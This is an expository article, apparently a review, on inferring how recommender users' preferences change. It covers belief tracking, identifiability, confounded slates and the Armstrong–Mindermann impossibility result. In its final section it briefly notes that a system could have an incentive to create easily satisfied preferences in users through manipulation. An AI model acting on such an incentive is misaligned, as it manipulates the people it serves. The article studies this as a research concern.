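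Filtering accounts for the items on the slate, but it doesn't use the recommender's choice of slate as evidence about the user. This is correct if the recommender chooses slates using only the recorded history. But if it also uses purchases on another site, which aren't in the log, a news-heavy slate is evidence that the user already likes news. A model trained on such logs would learn this association, and in a simulation where every user gets news-heavy slates, it would predict that they all like news. An analyst could easily mistake this for the slates' influence on users. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions, because the system wrongly treats its own actions as evidence, and finds that they don't arise when there are no hidden factors of this kind.

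Smoothing uses later clicks to improve the estimate of an earlier state. Let m(z) be the probability of all the later clicks for a user who is now in state z. It equals 1 at the last step, and the analyst works backwards from there:

m(z) = Σ P(z′ | z, s) · P(x′ | s′, u′) · m′(z′), where primes mark the next step.

The belief about the starting state is then

start(z) ∝ prior(z) · P(x | s, u) · m(z), with x and s taken from the first step.

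Suppose the user clicks news on two news-heavy slates in a row. For someone who started as a news lover, the second click had probability 0.967. For someone who started as a sport lover, it had probability 0.2 × 0.967 + 0.8 × 0.351 = 0.474. Given both clicks, the chance that the user started as a news lover is 84.9%, and the chance that they were one at the second click is 91.0%. The difference of about 6 points is the probability that the first slate turned them from a sport lover into a news lover. A model with fixed preferences would give 88.4% at both times.

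### Learning without knowing the dynamics

No operator knows the 0.2 in this example, or even which variables z should contain. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network to do the tracking. The network reads the history and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, u′. The choice model, which stays fixed throughout, turns this belief and the next slate into click probabilities:

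P(x′ | s′, history) = Σ P(x′ | s′, u′) · P(u′ | history), with the sum running over possible preferences.

Training adjusts the network so that the clicks users actually made get a high probability. It never needs to see a preference.

For example, among users whose history is a single news click on an 80% news slate and who now see another such slate, 83.6% click news under the dynamics above. If the network outputs a 50% belief in "news lover", the choice model predicts 65.9%, and the average loss (minus the log of the probability given to the actual click) is 0.525. If the network outputs 78.7%, the prediction is 83.6% and the loss falls to 0.446, the lowest possible. Minimizing the loss therefore leads the network to the same belief as the exact calculation, and the network accounts for the slate's effect without representing the 0.2 explicitly.

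With only two types of user, this inference is too easy because each click rate corresponds to exactly one belief. This is no longer true with a third type, who likes news and sport equally. On a balanced slate, these users click news half the time, and so does a group split evenly between news lovers and sport lovers. A network trained only on balanced slates could output either belief with the same loss. An 80% news slate would distinguish the two beliefs, because the indifferent users would click news 80% of the time and the mixed group 65.9%.

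Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about a user's preferences can fit the same choices. In their simulations, restricting the form of the belief was enough to recover good estimates. The simulations represent preferences as directions on a circle, and the network's belief is a weighted mixture of four bell curves around that circle. The mixture can represent that a user loves either news or sport but probably nothing in between, which a single bell curve could not. Establishing whether past choices are enough to determine preferences in general would require proofs about identifiability.

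Research on language models gives some reason to expect a network trained on prediction to track hidden states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) explains that the best possible prediction of the next token, or piece of text, needs only a belief over the hidden states and a rule linking each state to what comes next. Carroll and colleagues use the choice model as that rule and have the network learn to form the belief. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found such beliefs in the internal activations of transformers, the type of network Carroll and colleagues use.

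*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a network trained to predict the next token can lack a complete belief at the point where it computes its output. Carroll and colleagues' network can partly compensate because it processes the whole history at every step instead of relying on a compact summary. Even so, accurate click predictions alone don't show what the network has inferred about the user.

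### Why fix the choice model in advance?

The Baum–Welch algorithm is the standard way to learn every part of a hidden Markov model at once. It starts with a guess at the transition probabilities and the choice probabilities. It then uses smoothing to estimate how often users were in each hidden state, what they clicked there and where they moved next. From these estimates it recalculates both sets of probabilities, and it repeats the process until the probabilities settle. The same general approach, expectation maximisation, also fits input-output models, so in principle it can handle transitions that depend on the slate.

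Carroll and colleagues call an extension to their problem promising, despite their objections about linear dynamics and the size of the hidden state. The objection about linearity is weaker than it looks, because a table of transition probabilities between a finite number of states can express any rule, however irregular. But the table grows quickly as states are added. In their simulation, preferences can point in 36 directions, so adding ten levels of mood would make 360 states, with 129,240 transition probabilities to estimate for each kind of slate.

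Joint learning also doesn't determine what the hidden states mean. Baum–Welch might find a state in which users click news 97% of the time on news-heavy slates. These users may value news highly, or they may click whatever is at the top of the page out of habit. Interpreting the state as a preference requires an assumption about how values lead to clicks, which a fixed choice model provides. Carroll and colleagues add that the earlier work they know of on preference shifts assumed the entire dynamics, so assuming only the choice rule is a step forward.

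Later work has shown that an analyst can learn part of the choice rule, at least when preferences are fixed. In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) still add a random bonus to each item's value, but they estimate the distribution of the bonuses instead of assuming a Gumbel distribution. Slates of different sizes make this possible. They compare the Boltzmann rule with the exponomial model for items worth 3, 1 and 2. When only the items worth 3 and 1 are available, both models give the better item an 88.1% chance of being chosen. When the item worth 2 is added, the chance of choosing the worst item is 9.0% under the Boltzmann rule and 5.3% under the exponomial model.

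On synthetic data, Krause and Oosterhuis's method inferred preferences reliably under a range of choice rules, while methods that assumed a particular rule did well only when that rule was correct. Their method still requires independent bonuses, so it doesn't solve the problem of near-identical items. Changing preferences would make inference harder, because a surprising click could come from an unusual bonus or from a new taste.

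### Trying out a recommender before launch

Once the network is trained, the operator can use it to forecast how an existing user would respond to a new recommender. The network takes the user's real history and outputs a belief about their next preferences. The new recommender uses the same history to pick a slate. The choice model gives the probability of each click, and the simulation samples a click from those probabilities. It then adds the slate and the click to the history and repeats the process. The operator runs many simulations and averages the beliefs at each step. For a new user, the simulation starts from an empty history and the network's average belief about the whole population.

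The simulated clicks are necessary because the new recommender may choose slates based on them. Consider the user for whom the belief is 78.7% after a news click. Suppose the new recommender shows an 80% news slate after each news click and a balanced slate after each sport click, and that balanced slates don't change anyone's preferences. In 83.6% of the simulated futures, the user's next click is on news, which leads to a second news-heavy slate and a belief of 94.3%. In the rest, the user clicks sport and gets a balanced slate, and the belief ends at 32.6%. The average final belief across the simulated futures is 84.1%.

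Skipping the clicks and applying the average mix of slates to the average user gives 85.8%, which is too high because only sport lovers can be converted, and they are also the users most likely to click sport and so avoid the second news-heavy slate. Adding each simulated click to the history accounts for this connection. Carroll and colleagues compare each run to drawing one user from the population and following that user's choices.

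### What if the other recommender had been there from the start?

Forecasts that start from users' current preferences do not account for how the old recommender has already changed them. If it has turned most sport lovers into news lovers, a new recommender that does the same will appear to have little effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimate how each user's preferences would have developed if the new recommender had been used from the start. They use these estimates to penalise recommenders for unwanted shifts.

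When the dynamics are known, the analyst uses smoothing to estimate the user's starting state, then runs the model forward under the other recommender. For the user who clicked news twice, smoothing gave an 84.9% chance of having started as a news lover. If balanced slates don't change anyone's preferences, the user's chance of being a news lover would have stayed at 84.9% with a balanced feed instead of rising to 91.0%.

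Rerunning the model from the user's starting preferences describes people who started out like the user, rather than this particular user. Suppose the analyst learns that an 80% news slate converted a certain sport lover, as it does 20% of them, and asks whether a 60% news slate, which converts 10%, would have done so too. Rerunning the model gives 10%. The right answer for this user is 50% if the 80% slate would also convert everyone the 60% slate converts, and 0% if the two slates convert entirely different people. The analyst can't tell from any log how much the two groups overlap, because nobody sees both slates at the same moment.

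Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, study this problem for a patient who died of breast cancer after an insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know the chance that regular scans would have saved her, but even when every transition probability is known, Haugh and Singal can only calculate upper and lower bounds on that chance. This matters less for an average over many users, because running the model forward from their starting states is then the right calculation.

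When the dynamics are unknown, Carroll and colleagues use two more networks, one of which estimates the user's initial preferences. This network is trained to predict the user's first click, so it takes only the later steps as input. The analyst then multiplies its output by the probability of the first click under each possible preference. This correction treats the first click and the later record as separate pieces of evidence, which they may not be. If the recommender shows a certain slate only after a news click, that slate reveals the first click. In the feed example, the analyst would count the same click twice and reach a belief of 88.4% instead of 73.4%. The problem doesn't affect Carroll and colleagues' simulation, because the past slates there didn't depend on clicks.

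Google researchers have similarly inferred real users' earlier preferences from their later behaviour. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) modelled how new YouTube Music users pick favourite artists when they sign up. They estimated the tastes users had arrived with from the artists those users listened to most in the following weeks. They note that the sign-up choices affect early recommendations, and so the listening, but expect searches and exploration to weaken this effect over time.

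The remaining network predicts preferences under the other recommender, given the estimated starting preferences and the simulated history so far. Carroll and colleagues train it to reconstruct each user's actual clicks, since nobody has data on clicks under the other recommender. This may leak information, because the starting estimate already uses the clicks that the network has to predict. In the two-step example, a user whose first click was on news gets a starting estimate of 84.9% if the second click was also on news, and 14.6% if it was on sport. A flexible network could infer the second click from the estimate. In a long history the estimate can't encode every click, but some of the leak would remain.

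*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of leak in simulated chatbot users. Developers often train such simulators on labels that describe a whole conversation, such as whether the user bought something. In one example, a good recommendation leads to a purchase 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and the assistant in the training data made each equally often. The simulator learns that half of all users buy. When a new assistant makes only good recommendations, the simulated users still buy half the time, rather than 80% of the time.

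Tennenholtz and colleagues also tested simulated shoe shoppers on assistants that were absent from the training data. In conversations of six or more turns, total words per shopper varied 7.19 times as much as among real people when the simulator used whole-conversation labels. The ratio was 1.44 when the simulator inferred the shopper's state at each turn from the conversation so far. Another of their remedies is to condition only on facts fixed before the interaction begins. A feed operator, for example, could use people's sign-up answers.

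Recovering only the initial preferences, and not the rest of the internal state, also loses accuracy. Suppose half of all sport lovers are open-minded, and a news-heavy slate converts them with probability 0.4, while the other half are stubborn and never change. The average is 0.2, as before. A user who starts as a sport lover and then clicks sport on five news-heavy slates in a row has an 88% chance of being stubborn. If the analyst could recover the whole state, the chance of a news-heavy slate converting this user at the start of another feed would be only 4.7%. But a belief about initial preferences includes only "sport lover", so the simulation uses 20%. Carroll and colleagues accept this loss of accuracy as "the best we can do without further assumptions".

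An operator that knew exactly how a user's preferences had changed would still have to decide which preferences to serve. A sport lover who has come to prefer news may be glad of a news-heavy feed that their earlier self would have disliked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes such cases by replacing the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with a family of them, so that the same event can be good under one set of preferences and bad under another.

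### What the method assumes

The method needs a known choice rule, clicks that depend only on current preferences and the slate, varied past slates, and new histories that resemble the old ones.

Knowing the choice rule includes knowing how noisy the clicks are. The version that Carroll and colleagues test also assumes that users always click something. They suggest adding a "none of these" option to every slate so that users could scroll past. The analyst would then have to decide how valuable that option is relative to the others.

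In this model, moods, beliefs and tiredness can affect a user's clicks only by changing their preferences. Real users may break this rule. For example, a tired news lover who clicks at random on a slate that is 80% news will click news 80% of the time. If the analyst considers only news lovers and sport lovers, the belief that fits these clicks is 73% "news lover", so a group of tired news lovers looks as if more than a quarter of them have switched to sport. The rule also excludes users who click on something to get more of it later. And because the method treats preferences as whatever drives the current click, someone who reads gossip every night but wishes they didn't counts as liking gossip.

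The past slates have to vary because the network can learn the effect of a slate only from users who saw something like it. If the old recommender always showed 80% news, the log contains no direct evidence about balanced slates, although the network will still produce a forecast for them. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, half of the past histories come from a recommender that chose at random among many kinds of slate. The other half come from one that showed an even spread of content 80% of the time and a random kind of slate otherwise. Carroll and colleagues expect real platforms to have varied data too, because these platforms have usually run many different policies.

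A new recommender can still produce sequences of slates and clicks that no past user went through. The simulation then depends on how well the network extrapolates, and errors can build up because each simulated click becomes part of the next input. Hsu and colleagues similarly say that their model of YouTube Music needs reasonably varied training data and a new policy that is not radically different from the old ones.

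Their results suggest that forecasts can work when these conditions hold. Using only data from the old sign-up policy, they simulated 200,000 users under a new one. The simulation predicted that users would select 1.36% more artists and see 1.02% fewer. After the launch, 500,000 users selected 1.17% more artists and saw 0.78% fewer. The margin of error for the change in selections included zero in both the simulation and the launch data, so the fall in artists seen is the firmer result. The test covered a single sign-up session and a modest change of policy. It also checked only what users did, because there was no independent measure of what they preferred.

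## When histories can reveal how preferences change

People who click news today are more likely than others to click news tomorrow. The first click may have given them a taste for news, or they may have liked it for years. Economists faced the same question about unemployment, because people who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. James Heckman set out the two explanations in 1981. Under state dependence, a spell without work itself makes the next one more likely. Under heterogeneity, some people face a higher risk all along, and last year's spell is only a sign of it. A temporary jobs programme would have lasting benefits in the first case but not in the second. Similarly, a month of news-heavy slates has a lasting effect on users only if what they see or click affects their later choices.

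### Two clicks are not enough

Suppose half of a feed's users always prefer news and half always prefer sport. Every slate is balanced, and users click their favourite kind with probability 0.881. The second click then matches the first 79.0% of the time (0.881² + 0.119²). Suppose a second population consists of identical users whose first click is random and who then click the same kind again with probability 0.790. In both populations, 39.5% of users click news twice, 39.5% click sport twice and 21.0% click one of each. An analyst with only two clicks per user therefore couldn't tell the populations apart, however many users there were.

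The third click distinguishes the two populations. After two news clicks, the third is news with probability 0.867 in the first population, where tastes are fixed, because most people who click news twice are news lovers. In the second, where users follow a habit, the probability is still 0.790, because only the last click matters. With about 140 users, the gap between the two predictions is two standard errors. The gap is larger after one click of each kind. Users who clicked news and then sport go back to news 50% of the time in the first population and 21% of the time in the second.

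Identical users whose choices depend on their last two clicks could still match the first population, whose tastes are fixed, on all three clicks. A fourth click would distinguish the two populations. After news, news and sport, the next click is news 79% of the time with fixed tastes and 50% of the time with the two-click habit. But identical users with unlimited memory could produce any record, however long, so the analyst has to assume that only a limited number of recent clicks affect the next one.

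An operator who controls the slates can find out faster whether tastes are fixed or clicking news creates a habit. The operator shows a random group of users only news at the first step, then a balanced slate at the next. On the balanced slate, 50% of this group will click news if tastes are fixed, compared with 79% if clicking news creates a habit.

Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu gave more general conditions in 2009 for populations with a limited number of types. In the simplest case, where past choices have no direct effect on later ones, three steps per person can be enough. The recorded circumstances of the choice, such as the slate, must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond to them differently enough. If the previous choice affects the next one and the rules stay the same over time, six steps can be enough.

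Those results assume that a person's type never changes. In 2012, Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum allowed for a hidden state that does change, as a preference might. They proved that four steps of data are enough to determine how the state moves and how it affects choices if the rules are constant over time, and five steps if they aren't. Different hidden states must produce sufficiently different patterns in the data, and the analyst needs a further assumption to tell which state is which.

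These numbers are encouragingly small, but they are steps per person in an unlimited population where everyone follows the same rules. The theorems also assume that the circumstances of each choice depend only on the step before. A recommender that builds each slate from months of clicks violates that assumption.

### When the recommender picks slates to suit the user

On Monday, the users with fixed tastes from the earlier example all get a balanced slate. On Tuesday, the recommender shows a news-heavy slate to everyone who clicked news and a sport-heavy slate to everyone who clicked sport. On Wednesday, everyone gets a balanced slate again. Users who saw the news-heavy slate click news 79% of the time, compared with 21% for those who saw the sport-heavy slate. Nobody's tastes have changed, but this difference makes the news-heavy slate appear to have had a very large effect.

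If the recommender had assigned Tuesday's slates by coin toss, both groups would have clicked news 50% of the time on Wednesday. A real effect would still have been visible. If the news-heavy slate had turned a fifth of the sport lovers who saw it into news lovers, as in the earlier example, 58% of all the users who saw it would have clicked news. Comparing only users with the same Monday click would also remove the false effect, but that is impossible here because everyone who clicked news on Monday got the same slate on Tuesday.

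*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) shows how misleading such data can be. In its example, a delivery app lists a sushi place and a pizzeria, and half of the customers prefer each. A third restaurant joins, selling expensive sushi that nobody orders. The app shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Among customers who see the third restaurant, 90% order from the original sushi place, compared with 10% of those who don't see it. The third restaurant has no effect on anyone's choice, but an analyst might conclude that the overpriced rival makes the ordinary sushi look attractive, which is a familiar finding in marketing.

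Wang proves that any record of slates and choices is compatible with perfectly rational users if the slates may depend on the users' preferences. Suppose that everyone who chose an item from a slate likes that item more than any other, and that the recommender happened to show them that slate. This explanation fits every possible dataset, so no pattern of choices can be evidence against it without some knowledge of how the recommender assigned the slates.

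Wang therefore proposes estimating a different quantity, the share of the whole population that would choose an item if everyone saw the same slate. The data put limits on this share. The lower limit counts everyone who chose the item from that slate or from a larger one containing all the same options. The upper limit excludes everyone who could have had the item but took something else on the slate. In the app, exactly 50% of customers would order the ordinary sushi from the two-restaurant list, and between 45% and 50% would order it from the longer list. The third restaurant therefore can't have made the ordinary sushi more popular. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 5% of customers who ordered sushi without seeing the expensive place and might have preferred it.

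Comparing cities with different tastes can remove this uncertainty. Wang assumes that the app follows the same rule everywhere, and that its chance of showing someone a list depends only on what that person would choose from it. Suppose 80% of customers in a second city are sushi lovers. Of all customers there, 8% see the two-restaurant list and order sushi, and 18% see it and order pizza. In the original city the figures are 5% and 45%. The implied shares of sushi and pizza lovers add up to 100% in both cities only if the app shows the two-restaurant list to 10% of sushi lovers and 90% of pizza lovers. The method requires at least as many cities as there are items on the list.

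Data from two months could replace data from two cities if tastes shifted between the months and the recommender chose slates by the same rule in both. The rule would probably change, though, because most recommenders retrain on new clicks and match slates to users more closely by the second month. Wang's results cover one choice per person, and the paper leaves recommenders that learn from earlier choices to future work.

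None of this is necessary when slates are random, because the people who see a slate are a fair sample of the population. The share of them who choose an item from it is the share Wang wants to estimate.

### What the log has to record

Few operators would want to fill a feed at random, but unlike most researchers, they can know everything that went into the choice of a slate and account for it. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, show how a company can lose this advantage through ordinary engineering. In their simulation, a team trains a click model each day on the previous day's log. For one day, the recommender uses an extra fact about users, which the team then drops to keep the system simple. The next model learns from recommendations that depended on the missing fact, attributes its influence to the items, and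 gets fewer clicks.

The click rate recovers a day later, once the training log comes from a recommender that didn't use the fact. If the team instead runs both versions side by side and trains them on a shared log, the simpler version's click rate stays low throughout the test. Training each version on its own log solves the problem but leaves less data for each. Tracing preferences over several years is harder, because the log will span many versions of the recommender, and each may have used different facts.

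One way around this is to record the recommender's own randomness. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose also logging an item that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely it was to show that item relative to the one the user saw. Suppose the two items were a news story and a match report. The system may have picked them as candidates for reasons that nobody recorded, but chance decided which one the user saw. If the odds were three to one for news for some users and three to one for sport for others, the analyst can give more weight to the less likely outcomes, so that the users who saw news and those who saw sport have the same mix of tastes.

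The estimate is the effect of news as this recommender delivers it. If its news stories are shorter than its match reports, the estimate includes the effect of length. Athey and colleagues say that systems don't usually log the probability of every item shown, because this takes a lot of computation when the catalogue is large, and many systems draw an item without calculating its probability. Calculating the ratio for a single pair takes less computation, and systems that first narrow the catalogue to a shortlist often already log the items they didn't show.

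To study preference change, the analyst would use next week's clicks as the outcome. But a news story today may lead to a news click, which leads to more news tomorrow, so the difference between the groups a week later combines the effect of the story with the effect of the slates that followed from it. Showing both groups the same slates in between would isolate the story's effect. Even then, the experiment would show only that the story changed later choices. The analyst would still need a choice model to determine whether the story changed what users like, tired them, or taught them something.

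### When showing an item changes the user

In *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) state that an analyst can recover changing preferences from a recommender's logs, though the scale of each recovered preference may be stretched or reversed. They assume that the analyst knows the user's starting state. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) ask when the analyst can work out that starting state, given that every recommendation moves the user away from it.

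Their model represents a user's preferences p and each item q as arrows of length 1. A user's affinity for an item is the inner product p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the user consumes the item, the preferences become

p_new = (p + η·(p·q)·q), rescaled to length 1,

where η is a positive number that expresses how impressionable the user is. An item the user likes pulls the arrow towards it, and an item the user dislikes pushes the arrow away.

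Suppose a user's affinity is 0.6 for news and 0.8 for sport, and η is 0.5. The recommender shows a news story first and records the affinity of 0.6. The story moves the preferences to (0.9, 0.8), which rescales to (0.747, 0.664). When the recommender then shows a match report, it records an affinity of 0.664. An analyst who treats the two readings as simultaneous will underestimate how much the user originally preferred sport. An analyst who knows η can calculate the rescaling factor of 1.204 from the first reading, then multiply 0.664 by it to recover the original 0.8.

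Dean and Morgenstern prove that this kind of reconstruction works locally if the recommended items span the space of tastes, meaning that no direction of taste is at right angles to all of them. This condition fails if, for example, there are three kinds of content and a user has only seen news, because the user could have any balance of taste between the other two. "Locally" means that no slightly different starting point would have produced the same readings, though a very different one might have.

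The proof assumes that the analyst knows η and observes the affinities exactly. Ratings or viewing times might come close to exact observations, but a single click is a much cruder measurement. An analyst would normally deal with noise by measuring again, but here each new measurement shifts the preferences a little further. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimation from noisy readings to future work.

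A recommender optimized for high affinity also gains little from collecting varied readings. In this model, it can keep showing one item that the user mildly likes. With η at 0.1, ten showings raise affinity from 0.5 to 0.83. The total loss compared with perfect recommendations stays below a fixed limit however long this continues, so the recommender performs well while learning very little about the user.

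Repetition also shrinks the differences between users. If one user starts with an affinity of 0.3 for an item and another with 0.8, showing each of them the item twenty times raises their affinities to 0.90 and 0.99. An analyst whose log begins after those showings would need very precise measurements of their affinities to work out how far apart they started.

Dean and Morgenstern also describe how to leave preferences nearly unchanged. The recommender draws items at random from a mix whose main direction matches the user's initial preferences, so that the items' effects on those preferences roughly cancel out. The method works if the catalogue is rich enough and users become less impressionable over time. It would also make repeated measurement more informative, but the recommender has to know the initial preferences to design the mix.

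### When the user is still learning

A new subscriber to a film service might watch thrillers and comedies equally often in the first month and mostly thrillers after that. The subscriber's taste may have changed, or they may have always preferred thrillers and needed a month to find out. The difference matters a good deal to an operator who is worried about manipulating people, but the method of Carroll and colleagues would show a change in both cases because it infers whatever drives the current choice.

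*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the true values never change. The user chooses repeatedly and finds out how rewarding each choice is. An observer tries to infer the values from the choices alone, and what the observer can learn depends on how the user learns.

A no-regret learner is a user whose average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. The observer can find this user's best option by guessing the user's last choice at every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses exceeds the user's own total loss by at most 1. When the user moves between several situations, the observer remembers the last choice in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

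Learning more about this user is impossible in general. Someone who watches only thrillers may find everything else unbearable, or may like all films equally and not bother to look further. In either case, the person is a no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can guarantee a shrinking average error in the inferred values. They also prove that no method can guarantee this for the choice probabilities that a Boltzmann-rational user with those values would have.

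The other kind of user follows the Boltzmann rule with estimated values that approach the true ones. The observer can estimate this user's preferences by applying the Boltzmann formula in reverse to each option's share of all choices so far. Suppose a subscriber with β = 2 values thrillers 1 point above comedies, but chooses the first ten films at random and knows their own taste from then on. The expected shares give a difference of 0.84 points after 100 films and 0.98 after 1,000.

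Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks to zero if the user learns fast enough and keeps trying every option. The observer must know β and fix the sum of the values, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the choice probabilities. The guarantee is weak for options the user rarely picks, because the error bound divides by the smallest choice probability.

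They conjecture that some algorithm can also match the user's eventual choice probabilities, with a total error that grows no faster than β times the square root of the number of options times the number of steps. They make a similar conjecture for users who move between situations. Either conjecture would imply a guarantee about finding the best option, which they list as an open problem for Boltzmann learners. For a single set of options, their result on values already gives a weaker guarantee. If no estimated value is off by more than e, the option that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one. The conjectured bound would be stronger because it doesn't depend on how often the user picks the least popular option.

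An analyst can't use any of these results to determine whether a user's tastes are changing or the user is still learning what they like. A subscriber whose taste for thrillers grew during the first month could make exactly the same choices as one who was discovering that they already liked them. Asking people what they like when they sign up wouldn't resolve this, because someone who is still learning doesn't know yet. The operator could give a random group of subscribers better descriptions of the films and see whether their choices stabilize sooner, as they should if the other subscribers lacked information. But a good description of a thriller might also give someone a new taste for thrillers.

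### When preferences may change at every step

How preferences change is hardest to infer when the model allows any change at any time. Suppose a user alternates between news and sport for twenty clicks on balanced slates. A user who likes both equally would produce this exact sequence about once in a million tries, while one who switched favourites before every click would produce it 8% of the time. If the model doesn't penalize changes of preference, the best-fitting explanation is always that users strongly prefer whatever they are clicking at the moment.

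Behaviour determines rewards even less fully when people plan ahead. Shehab and colleagues show that if rewards can differ at every step, a complete description of someone's behaviour leaves one undetermined number for every situation at every step. They therefore look for the explanation in which the reward function changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending the final stretch for as long as a single reward function can explain all of it. When that fails, it marks a switch and begins a new stretch. They prove that no other explanation has fewer switches. However, another explanation may have the same number of switches at different times, and the reward function within each stretch can still be ambiguous in the same ways as fixed rewards.

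The algorithm needs a lot of data when it must estimate behaviour from examples. Shehab and colleagues tested it on simulated agents that moved around a 25-square grid for 50 steps while their rewards changed five times. It found all five changes from 8 million runs, an average of 3.5 from 1 million, and an average of 1.1 from 200,000. The method chooses the simplest explanation that fits within the margin of error, so with too little data it tends to miss real changes but rarely reports false ones.

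All of those runs came from agents whose rewards changed in the same way at the same moments. A feed user provides one history. An analyst could pool many users' histories if something like an election changed their interests together, but not if each user's tastes changed for private reasons.

Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that change constantly but depend on only a few features. In their test, the agents' rewards depended on a home square and a water square in a grid, and the weight of each drifted from step to step. The method recovered both features and their changing weights, up to shifts and rescaling, from the agents' exact choice probabilities. The inferred rewards also predicted behaviour accurately when the researchers added barriers to the grid. The equivalent assumption for a feed would be that a user has a few lasting interests and only their weights change.

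Another option is to limit the total amount of change, which suits tastes that drift gradually. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Cha, 2025) uses this approach to infer changing priorities from decisions about resources, such as how a hospital allocates its beds. The method fits priorities to each decision and penalizes large changes from one period to the next. Without the penalty, small errors in the data can make the estimates jump, even when only one set of priorities would exactly explain a given period's decision. If the penalty is too large, the estimates lag behind real changes.

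The analyst's assumption about how preferences change affects the result. If someone's interest in news fades steadily over six months, a method that looks for few switches may report one abrupt change. A penalty on total drift may make a sudden change look gradual. More clicks per week would help distinguish gradual from sudden changes, but most users' histories are too sparse for that.

| What can look like, or hide, a preference change | What resolves it | Do ordinary logs contain it? |
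|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between users | At least three steps per user, or about six if past choices also matter, and a limit on how far back their influence reaches | The steps, for returning users; the limit is an assumption |
| Slates chosen to suit the user | Random slates, or a record of what else the system could have shown and how likely it was | Slates and clicks, but often not the probabilities |
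| Recommendations that move preferences | A known rule for the movement, accurate affinity readings and sufficiently varied items | Sometimes ratings or viewing times, but not the rule |
| A user who is still learning | An assumption that the true values are fixed, plus choices noisy enough to show how options compare | The choices, but not what the user knew |
| Preferences free to change at every step | A limit on the number of switches, the total drift or the number of features, and many histories with the same changes | Many histories, but rarely with the same changes; the limit is an assumption |

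## What goes wrong when the choice model is wrong

Under the Boltzmann rule, someone who reads gossip until two every morning counts as preferring gossip to sleep. A friend might think this person values sleep more but has poor self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no record of behaviour, however long, can show which explanation is correct.

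### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which expresses what the person wants, and a planner p, which covers everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and false beliefs. The person's behaviour is then p(R). They suppose that the observer already knows exactly what the person does in every situation, so more data can't help. The observer still has to infer both p and R from p(R) alone.

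Any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same actions. Three explanations are especially easy to construct. The gossip reader may want nothing and act by reflex. They may want, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and succeed perfectly. Or they may hate everything they do and reliably pick the option they like least. The sport lover with β = −2, who clicked just like a news lover, was a milder case of the third explanation.

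Observing someone in a second environment can help identify their rewards if the choice model is known. It doesn't help here, because each of these explanations can account for the reader's behaviour in every environment. Whatever a machine does based on its guess, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Suppose the shortest program for the gossip reader's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. A planner and reward function that produce this behaviour can't be much shorter, because adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns them into a program for the behaviour. The reflex explanation is barely longer than 10,000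 bits, because it consists of the behaviour plus an instruction to ignore the reward. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward adds only a few bits. So every sensible account of what the reader wants has a counterpart of about the same length in which the reader wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps for any programming language that can express such instructions briefly. They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible account is longer than the reflex one. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. But even if the sensible account were the shortest, its rivals would be slightly longer, and under a standard simplicity prior each extra bit only halves an explanation's probability.

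A follow-up forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, because only the predictions matter. A system that serves the gossip reader can't treat the two accounts as interchangeable, because they would lead it to do opposite things.

The same ambiguity affects claims that someone's preferences have changed. Suppose a user sees manipulative advertisements and starts buying products they never wanted before. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this behaviour fits both a user who has new preferences and pursues them rationally, and a user who has the old preferences but no longer acts on them. A system that assigns even a small probability to the new preferences may have an incentive to create them if they are very easy to satisfy.

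### Assumptions that people already share

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and want to find the smallest set that would make it possible to infer the rest from data.

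In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens, or she may think his confident play shows that he has them and want to flatter him by letting him win. Watching how she plays when she knows his hand could show which she wants, but only if the observer already makes assumptions about how people pursue their goals. The observer could also look at how she reaches the decision. If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would still have to establish what each variable in the program represents.

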